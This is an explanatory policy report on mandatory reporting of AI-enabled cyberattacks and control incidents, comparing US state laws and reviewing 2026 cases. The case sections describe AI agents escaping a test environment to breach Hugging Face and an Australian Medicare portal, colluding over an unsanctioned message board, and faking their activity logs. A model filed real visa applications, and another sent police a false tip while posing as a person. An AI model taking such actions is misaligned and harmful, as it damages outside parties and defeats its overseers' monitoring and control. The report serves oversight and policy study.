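# Mandatory reporting of AI-enabled cyberattacks and safety incidents by AI developers

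## What is an incident reporting duty, and which AI events could fall under it?

An incident reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell a public authority, within a set time, that a certain kind of dangerous or harmful event has happened. Other fields have long had such duties. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine American industries with established reporting systems, including nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and dams. In the European Union, a company that suffers a personal data breach must normally notify a supervisory authority within 72 hours.

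More recently, lawmakers have begun placing similar duties on frontier developers, the companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each law defines that group differently, usually by the computing power used to train a model and sometimes by the company's revenue. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have such laws, but the United States has none at the federal level. Reuters journalists Merken and Scarcella explained in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (September 2026) that no federal law broadly requires a developer to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm.

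### Why governments want reports

A developer has the logs, the test results and the engineers who can interpret them, while an authority has only what the developer publishes and what outsiders work out. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, base the case for compulsory reporting on this gap and on the point that companies might be most reluctant to disclose serious failures. That reluctance need not involve bad faith. Hoefer (2026) observes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a candid report may set out what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it. This information helps people trying to prevent the next failure, but it helps a plaintiff or prosecutor just as much.

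*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that testing a model before release looks for failures somebody has already thought of, while real use turns up others. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an IAPS paper led by Noam Kolt of the University of Toronto, says that better information could help developers manage risks and help policymakers write more precisely targeted rules.

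Events in 2026 gave the argument some support. In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in one of its tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) recounts that developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Some companies apparently had not known what their own systems had done.

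*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, adds that the public learned of the recent incidents only from researchers, government evaluators, the developers and the companies that the agents had breached. A report to an authority can stay confidential, and OpenAI did notify EU authorities about Hugging Face, so this is weaker evidence against the existing laws than it looks. Still, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had urged the UK government to avoid the situation the brief describes, where it finds out about new kinds of AI harm from the news.

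Wei and Heim distinguish two goals of incident reporting, learning from failures and holding companies responsible for them. They found that few reporting systems pursue both, because the goals tend to call for opposite designs. People report less freely to an office that may fine them. Arnold and Llerena argue that if reports go to an agency with little authority, society bears the burden of reporting but gets few of the benefits. The case for a reporting duty therefore depends partly on having a competent agency to receive the reports.

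### Four kinds of event

In an AI-enabled cyberattack, a person attacks a computer system and has an AI model do a substantial part of the work. A criminal might use a model to search a hospital's network for weaknesses, write the code that exploits them and sort the stolen files. The US National Security Agency warned in a press release (NSA, 2026) that malicious actors already use AI to automate the stages of an intrusion. The model's developer may notice such an attack in its logs, but it may see nothing if the attacker runs a downloaded copy of the model on private machines.

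A control incident can happen without an attacker. It involves an AI agent, which is a model connected to software that lets it act, for instance by browsing the web or running programs. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that was assigned to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete applications across May and August 2026, and the department processed none of them.

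The developer can also be the victim of an attack. An intruder may break into its network and copy a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards or supervision.

A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one. Suppose an agent under test finds a working password for a stranger's server and tries to log in, but a monitoring program cuts the connection before it gets in. The stranger is unharmed, but the developer has learned that its agent will attempt unauthorized access and that only one barrier stopped it. Other fields collect information on near misses. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites the international aviation rules, which require investigation of near misses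 without assigning blame, and the Basel II framework for banks, which treats near-miss data as an input to risk management.

Some events will fit more than one category. At a government workshop in May 2026, Sean McGregor, who developed the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, divided events into accidents, security incidents in which the AI system is the target, and misuse. He noted that misuse is also a security incident when the model has guardrails meant to block the request. For example, a criminal who tricks a hosted model into helping break into someone's network has both misused the model and defeated its security. If a law covers only one of these categories, the company's choice of label may determine whether anyone hears about the event.

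### The definitions of October 2026

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) gives the most careful official definitions so far. It comes from three US agencies: the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the current administration's term for advanced AI.

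The agencies define an SI control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions". The actions must compromise policies, controls or security measures that the operator imposed to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. Those limits may be explicit or implicit, so filing real visa applications could count even if the operator never wrote down a rule against it. The incident may happen during development, evaluation or use, and it counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. The definition depends heavily on what "significant" means, and the agencies have left a scale for scoring severity to future work.

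An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. The agencies therefore class actions caused by a prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page, as instructed. They do the same for actions caused by a backdoor that someone deliberately built into the model. They do not treat either kind of action as the primary cause of a control incident. The distinction is sound, since an agent that obeys a hidden command and one that leaves its task unprompted need different fixes. But it is hard to apply on the first day, when the company may know only that its agent did something strange.

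The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, which US law already defines as those in which a computer system or the information in it is the target. An agent that breaks into another company's server without being told to causes both. But an agent that moves money without authority, or operates machinery it should have left alone, may cause only a control incident.

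An SI control near-miss is an occurrence that did not result in a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. A near miss usually means an event that could have caused harm but did not, which is how Wei and Heim define it. The agencies' definition depends on how close the event came to a loss of control. If an agent escapes its test environment and reaches the internet but does no damage, Wei and Heim would call that a near miss, while the agencies would call it a control incident. It probably would not count as an incident under the definition of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose wording many regulators borrow, because that definition requires actual harm, as Sidhu and colleagues note.

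Even the agencies define control incidents in more than one way. In its press release announcing the document, the NSA (2026) describes them as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. An agent that switched off its own monitoring inside a laboratory would meet the document's definition but arguably not the press release's.

### The seven elements of a duty

An invented case shows what a reporting law has to settle. A developer called Halden is testing an agent on a copy of a warehouse's ordering system. On Friday at 22:00, without being told to, the agent finds a password in an old file, uses it to enter the live system of a supplier, Brightwater, and deletes 400 orders. The table applies an invented law to this case.

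| Element | What the law has to settle | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Duty holder | Who must report | Halden, which trained the agent and ran the test |
| Trigger | Which facts make a report compulsory | An AI agent enters an outside computer system without permission or instruction |
| State of knowledge | How sure the duty holder must be | Halden reasonably believes that this has happened |
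| Reporting clock | How much time there is, and from when | 72 hours from the moment of reasonable belief |
| Recipient | Which authority gets the report | The national cybersecurity agency |
| Content | What the report must include | What the agent did, when, to which systems, and whether it has stopped; a fuller account within 30 days |
| Consequence of silence | What follows if no report arrives | A fine, and a power to demand Halden's logs |

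The deadline for a report depends on both the length of the reporting period and what starts it, which may be the event or a certain level of knowledge about it. Suppose an engineer at Halden sees an alert on Monday at 09:00, matches it to the agent's activity by 16:00, and finishes a full investigation on Wednesday at 16:00. Under the invented law, the report is due on Thursday at 16:00, 72 hours after the match. If the law required confirmed knowledge, the report would be due on Saturday at 16:00. If the period started with the event, the report would be due on Monday at 22:00, six hours after the match.

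A 2023 US government report on cyber incidents supports the middle course. It proposed a reporting deadline of 72 hours from the time a company "reasonably believes" that a reportable incident has occurred, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (2023). It also recommended objective criteria for the trigger, according to another legal summary, *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting*. Arnold and Llerena give the reason for not demanding more certainty. Some facts, such as whether an agent deceived its developer, may become clear only after an investigation, and the purpose of a report is to produce such facts, so the law should not require them beforehand.

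If a reporting deadline runs from when a company discovers an incident or believes one has occurred, a company that monitors its agents badly starts the count late. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, 2026, an Anthropic model performing example tasks on random web pages sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected this only in late September. A 72-hour limit counted from discovery would not have shortened the two months before detection.

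Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, use a shorter list of four elements: addressee, trigger, period and consequence. If any one is missing, they argue, nobody can enforce the duty in practice. Their example of a duty with all four is in the EU's data protection regulation, which sets a 72-hour deadline, names an authority and provides for fines. They reject duties to report "without undue delay" as incomplete, because these set no fixed moment of breach. That seems too strict, because a court can find that a delay was undue. But the authority then has to argue over the circumstances of each case, whereas with a fixed period it would only have to show that the deadline had passed.

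A reporting law needs to say who must report, because otherwise the company that trained an agent and the company that used it can each wait for the other to do it. It also needs to say what a report must contain, or a single vague sentence may be enough to comply. Sidhu and colleagues describe a proposed standard form that covers the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the surrounding context.

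### Reports, notices and publications

Reporting an incident to an authority is one of several ways to tell others about it. In slides for a NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes such reports as formal, made within a defined window after the event, and usually one-way, from company to authority. NIST, NSA and CISA also list contacting affected parties, notifying government and informing the public as separate practices.

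The audiences need different things. Brightwater needs to hear from Halden on Monday so that it can change the password and restore its orders. The cybersecurity agency needs enough detail to judge whether other companies are at risk. Halden could meet its reporting duty in full even if the public got a summary months later or nothing at all. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic's message went to a public authority, but it was notice to a victim because Anthropic's model had misled the police. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) records a victim's complaint that the company took two months.

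Older US laws already separate these audiences. Merken and Scarcella explain that a publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify individuals when a breach exposes certain personal information. Neither rule would apply to Halden if it were privately owned and the deleted orders contained no personal data.

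In a voluntary threat report, a developer describes how criminals or foreign states have misused its models. Such reports can be detailed and useful to people who defend networks, but the developer chooses the cases, timing and level of detail, and readers cannot tell what it left out. The Frontier Model Forum advised governments against designing information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting obligations. Companies would presumably share less if doing so could trigger these obligations.

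### Pledges, guidance and binding duties

A pledge is a public promise by a state or company that no court or regulator can enforce directly. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) records one from Anthropic's safety policy, in which the company promises to tell an appropriate part of the US government when one of its models needs safeguards beyond ASL-2, a level on the company's own graded scale of protections. The promise has a duty holder, a trigger and, loosely, a recipient. It sets no deadline or penalty, and Anthropic can rewrite it. The Federal Trade Commission may still bring a case for deceptive practices against a company that misrepresents its safety measures, even though nobody could have sued the company simply to make it report.

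Guidance is official advice that a company can ignore without breaking the law. NIST, NSA and CISA call their practices voluntary, though the NSA's press release "strongly" encourages organisations to adopt them. Schwab and colleagues found that some guidance in finance has more force than its legal form suggests. Financial supervisors write to firms they already license and inspect, and a firm that disregards the letter can expect questions at the next inspection. AI developers have mostly had no such supervisor.

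A reporting duty is binding if the law requires the report and an authority can compel it or punish a failure to report. In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Whether this statement is binding depends on whether a statute backs it and what an agency could lawfully do to a developer that did not disclose an incident.

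## What have AI developers disclosed so far, when, and to whom?

Until the summer of 2026, developers disclosed dangerous uses of their models mostly through voluntary threat reports about what other people did with them. Since July 2026, developers have also had to explain what the models themselves did during tests and training, and they have handled those cases less consistently.

### Attacks directed by people

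In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming agent. On November 13 it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which attributed the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used the agent to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people stepped in at a few decision points.

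The group used Anthropic's hosted service, so the company could read the group's instructions and Claude's actions. It could see that the group had told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm, and that Claude had sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work. It could not see what the group did with other tools.

Anthropic wrote that over ten days it banned the accounts, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with authorities. It did not name the organisations or the authorities, and it did not publish technical indicators, such as the attackers' network addresses, that other companies could have searched for in their own logs. This left outsiders with little they could check, and some security researchers criticised Anthropic for not publishing the indicators.

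In February 2026, Google's threat intelligence group described malware called HONESTCUE in an update to its AI Threat Tracker series. The malware sent requests to Google's Gemini model and got back code for the next stage of an attack. Google had first observed samples in September 2025, about five months before it published. It could see more than Anthropic had because it had both the malware and the requests arriving at its service. Google disabled the assets associated with the activity but did not tie the malware to any known group.

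In a report of this kind, a company describes an outsider it caught. It has less reason to be open about an intrusion by its own model.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack run from end to end by an autonomous agent system that gained unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. It had reported it to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens, but it did not know whose model was responsible.

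OpenAI did not know either. According to its later technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On July 19 a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network. The next day OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and found the address of an OpenAI server in its own evidence. OpenAI published a notice on July 21.

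In that notice, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This fairly describes the July 19 alert, which concerned OpenAI's own systems. But Hugging Face had found and stopped the intrusion at its end several days earlier, and OpenAI connected the two events only after Hugging Face had gone public. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then, according to The Decoder.

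OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it began to suspect its own models of the breach, and told the public a day later. The notice gave few details. Arnold and Llerena listed questions it left unanswered, including how long the breach had gone undetected and whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before. They also doubted that any state law had required OpenAI to report.

OpenAI answered both questions in its technical report on August 26, 36 days after the notice. It had seen similar behaviour several times:

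- Around May 26, an internal team observed agents leaving messages for one another on a shared server and reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On June 27, a monitoring alert led responders to a test in which agents were using the same server to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On July 5, after the server had failed under the load, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, and cyber tests resumed on July 7.

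Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as warnings that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. OpenAI put it more mildly, conceding that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It said the significance of the agents' messages had not been apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. So some employees had seen the behaviour weeks before the people who would have had to report it understood its significance.

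On July 6, OpenAI promptly told JFrog, which makes the server software, about the flaw that the agents had exploited. Software companies have an established practice of reporting such flaws to one another, but no comparable practice for telling anyone that an AI agent has taken over an internal server. OpenAI does not mention notifying an authority in its account of early July.

On July 28, OpenAI also updated its July notice to say that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services in the same incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. It promised to keep notifying the owners of those services and said its review had so far found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face intrusion.

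### The outside investigation

OpenAI let outsiders examine what its agents had done, which few companies do after a security failure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, sent three people to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

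The inquiry was originally planned to last two days. For the first two visits, OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, it gave them 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators wrote that each return visit substantially deepened their understanding, which suggests that a two-day inquiry would have produced a noticeably worse account.

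OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions about what the agents did and why. The scope excluded the events of May, the later damage to OpenAI's infrastructure, the effectiveness of its safeguards, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators reported that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

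Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the data, and they estimate that they used about $400,000 in credits. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators wrote that they could not rule out that it had misled them in some of its analysis. They could not query the other, an internal research model that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents.

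For these reasons, the investigation is good evidence about the agents but weak evidence about OpenAI. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and checking it was outside their remit. The dates when OpenAI's staff noticed things in May, June and July therefore come mostly from OpenAI itself. Hugging Face can confirm only its contacts with OpenAI.

### Australia's Medicare statistics portal

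One of OpenAI's agents had already broken into an Australian government system when the company wrote on July 28 that it had found nothing else as serious. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament. Early on June 19, Australian time, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data.

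OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing past training and test runs after the Hugging Face incident. Its security team had documented it by August 12. Twenty-nine days later, on September 10, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.

The email went to an address where members of the public can report security flaws. OpenAI wrote that one of its models had identified a "security vulnerability", read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, and it offered to brief the agency's security staff.

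A reader could have taken the email for an ordinary bug report, and Services Australia seems to have handled it as one. Its staff checked the inbox once a day and saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They then spent several days confirming that the flaw existed. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting, Services Australia notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, on September 15 and first asked OpenAI for details on September 22. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the case nine days after the email.

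According to the same account, Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach.

The public learned of the breach from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who disclosed it in a speech at the United Nations on September 23 (Xinhua, *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system*, 2026). It was already September 24 in Australia, 97 days after the intrusion. Up to 54 days had passed before OpenAI documented the event, and at least 29 more before it emailed the government, which then had the email for 14 days before the speech. Government staff had worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to.

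Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that the agents had potentially compromised three government systems besides Medicare. The apology OpenAI published on September 28 also referred to Australian government "websites" in the plural.

OpenAI wrote in that apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), that it "should have handled our response better". It said it had meant to give agencies a detailed account after its investigation, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It also promised money for Australian cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). On October 6 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Pearlman (2026)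 noted in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that Altman was absent.

OpenAI's explanation plausibly describes what it intended, since it was reviewing what it described as billions of runs. But in July it had done the opposite, publishing findings it called preliminary one day after linking its models to the attack on Hugging Face. The obvious difference is that Hugging Face had already announced that attack and was looking for the attacker, while in August nobody in Australia knew there was anything to look for.

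### Google's and Anthropic's cases

Less is publicly known about Google. During a test run by an outside laboratory, its Gemini model hacked three companies. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. They do not say when the intrusions happened, when Google learned of them, or whether the laboratory or Google told the three companies.

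Anthropic searched for incidents of its own after OpenAI's July disclosure. It reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to an outside organisation's systems, according to *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 orgs during tests*. It published the cases on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's notice. Anthropic's later post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the access to a misconfiguration in a test environment that another company had supplied.

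The first review missed a batch of transcripts. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic found the batch in August while gathering material for METR, which was investigating the incidents, and that it contained a fourth intrusion. The intrusion dated from January 2026, so it had gone unnoticed for at least six months. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, published a letter asking Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular, a security testing firm, had seen unusual network traffic before July 23. According to the letter, Anthropic did not answer this question when lawmakers first asked it on August 10.

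In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on August 4 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test the institute ran. Anthropic's only role was to supply the model.

Anthropic disclosed two further cases in October, the visa applications and the false murder tip. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the model submitted one of the 20 visa applications in May and the rest in August, and that Anthropic told the State Department on October 8. The next day, Anthropic published a report that confirmed several incidents without naming the systems affected. Those systems became known when a State Department official described the applications and the Philadelphia police issued a statement about the tip.

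The Straits Times reported that the model in the Philadelphia case had presented itself to the police as someone who might know about the killing. According to Hoefer, Anthropic notified the department in early October.

### The dates compared

The first table below gives five dates for each main case. Dates for the Medicare case are in Australian time. "Detection" means when the developer noticed the event, even if someone else noticed it first.

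| Case | Event | Detection | Notice to those affected | Notice to government | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage using Claude | Start unknown | Mid-September 2025 | Within about ten days of detection | Within about ten days of detection | November 13, 2025, by Anthropic |
| Hugging Face | July 11–13, 2026 | July 19; link to Hugging Face found July 20 | July 20 | By July 16, from Hugging Face; OpenAI also told the EU's AI Office, date unknown | July 16, by Hugging Face; July 21, by OpenAI |
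| Medicare portal | June 19, 2026 | By August 12 | September 10; read September 11 | The same email | September 24, by the prime minister |
| Gemini and three companies | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Exact date unknown; after a newspaper's inquiry |
| Visa forms | May and August 2026 | Unknown | October 8 | The same notice | October 9, by Anthropic, without naming the department |
| False police tip | July 18, 2026 | Late September | Early October | The same notice | October 9, by the police |

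The second table shows the delays calculated from these dates. For Hugging Face, delays are counted from July 11, the first day of the compromise.

| Case | Event to detection | Detection to notice | Event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage using Claude | Unknown | About ten days at most | Unknown; about two months from detection |
| Hugging Face | 8 days | 1 day | 5 days (Hugging Face); 10 days (OpenAI) |
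| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 97 days |
| Gemini and three companies | Unknown | Unknown | Nearly two months, starting point unclear |
| Visa forms | Unknown | Unknown | 131–161 days for the May form; 39–69 days for the August forms |
| False police tip | About 65–74 days | Under three weeks | 83 days |

Among the 2026 cases where the order of events is known, Hugging Face is the only victim that noticed the intrusion before the developer told it. Services Australia did not know that an agent had been inside its portal. The State Department and the Philadelphia police had received what looked like submissions from the public. Hugging Face runs a technology platform and had its own AI-assisted system for detecting attacks, so it is a poor guide to what an ordinary agency or business would notice. In most cases of this kind, the developer may be the only party able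 to find out what happened.

However, developers were slow to discover incidents, and often did so only because someone else had disclosed something. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion in a review it began after the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic searched its test runs because of OpenAI's notice, and found the January case because METR had asked for material. Each disclosure led to the discovery of older events, a benefit that the two tables do not show. The tables also probably understate the usual delay, because they omit events that nobody has found yet.

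In the two OpenAI cases, the wait between detection and notice was one day for Hugging Face and at least 29 days for Services Australia. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of detection would have changed nothing in the first case, but would have brought the Australian email forward by at least 26 days.

Outsiders also contributed much of what the public learned. Hugging Face, the Australian prime minister and a newspaper each forced a disclosure or made one first. Anthropic has the better record of publishing on its own initiative, having disclosed the espionage campaign and the July intrusions and published the October report. But it did not name the State Department or the Philadelphia police, and readers learned that two of the systems belonged to public authorities only because both identified themselves.

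## What do the US state laws require?

Laws in three US states impose nearly the same reporting duty on frontier developers, but only California's is in force. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

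Illinois enacted its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in 2026. Fischer and Presta write that it also takes effect at the beginning of 2027. But according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers will not have to publish safety plans under it until 2028. Of the three laws, only California's could therefore have applied to the incidents of 2026.

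### The three duties compared

| Element | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty holder | Any company that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | The same as California |
| Trigger | A critical safety incident | The same definition | The same definition |
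| State of knowledge | Discovery | A determination that an incident has occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Reporting clock | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
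| Content | Date, reasons the event qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use of a model | The same | Date, reasons and short description; the state's reporting form also covers internal use |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from the public records law | Exempt | Exempt |
| Date of effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Beginning of 2027 |

The duty to report falls on the company that trained the model, even if someone else was running it. If the outside laboratory's test of Gemini had injured someone, Google, not the laboratory, would have had to consider whether to report it. The laws also cover models that a company has never released, such as the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, if they were trained with enough computing power.

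Every frontier developer has to report, but California and New York penalize only large developers for failing to do so. Large developers are those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The invented case of Halden shows how the reporting deadlines differ. Its engineer matched the alert to the agent's activity on Monday at 16:00 and finished investigating on Wednesday at 16:00. If the event had qualified, the Illinois report would have been due on Thursday at 16:00. New York's 72 hours run from a determination or a reasonable belief, and the statute does not specify which applies when they occur at different times, so Halden could argue for a Saturday deadline. In California, Halden would have had 15 days from "discovering" the incident, a term SB 53 does not define.

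All three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when a critical safety incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious physical injury. That report goes to an appropriate authority, such as the police. Because the event must already be a critical safety incident, the 24-hour rule speeds up some reports without adding to the events that need one. Fischer and Presta describe California's version as covering any accident that creates such a danger, which is broader than the law's text.

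None of the three reporting provisions requires a developer to tell the victim. Even if the Medicare intrusion had qualified under California's law, OpenAI would have had to report it to an office in California, not to Services Australia.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three states share one definition, with four limbs, as lawyers call the alternative branches of a legal test. An event qualifies if it meets any one of them:

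- The weights limb: someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
- The catastrophe limb: "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- The loss-of-control limb: "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
- The deception limb: a frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The limb excludes deception during an evaluation meant to bring out such behaviour, and it applies only if the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

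"Catastrophic risk" has a definition of its own. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
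- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The parts of the incident definition that cover model weights, catastrophes and loss of control all require actual harm. If an intruder copied the weights of even the most capable model, the developer would not have to report it until someone was hurt as a result. By then, the developer might struggle to connect the injury to the theft. The drafters could have used the wider definition in SB 53's whistleblower chapter, which also covers weights theft that damages property.

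Under the loss-of-control provision, injury to one person is enough, but the statutes do not define loss of control. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published a definition of a control incident that might help a court, though it has no legal force in any of the three states.

So only the deception provision can require a report before anyone is hurt. It is also the hardest provision to apply, because a developer has to judge the purpose of its model's behaviour and what that behaviour implies about future disasters.

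### The Hugging Face incident under the deception limb

In July 2026, AI agents taking a test of their ability to attack computer systems broke into Hugging Face to get the answers. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so only the provision on deception could have applied. Arnold and Llerena reviewed its conditions that month and found it uncertain whether each was met.

They thought the agents may have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, because the agents got around its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But the agents may instead have just used every available means to solve the task, and no public information at the time showed whether they had tried to hide their actions.

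Later evidence makes deception more likely. In September, the San Francisco news outlet Mission Local reported that the outside investigators had found agents faking parts of their own activity logs. A developer relies on such logs to monitor its agents, so faking them looks like a deceptive technique that subverts monitoring, whatever the agents' wider purpose was.

The exception for evaluations probably does not help OpenAI, because the text exempts only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. OpenAI's test measured offensive skill in a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena note that, to their knowledge, OpenAI had not contemplated an attack on a real company, let alone designed the test to produce one. Mission Local describes the law more loosely, as covering incidents "that happen outside of an evaluation". If regulators read it that way, most of the intrusions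 that developers disclosed in 2026 would be exempt, because they happened during tests.

The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is the main obstacle. Arnold and Llerena point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the possible consequences of its actions, and that a break-in causing little financial loss falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

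The deception limb arguably covers the incident. Hundreds of agents carried out a cyberattack that nobody had ordered and evaded their developer's control, and the definition of catastrophic risk includes both kinds of conduct. The limb requires only that the behaviour demonstrate increased risk, not that it cause catastrophic harm. But the statute gives no baseline for measuring the increase, and a developer could reasonably conclude that one contained intrusion did not meet the test.

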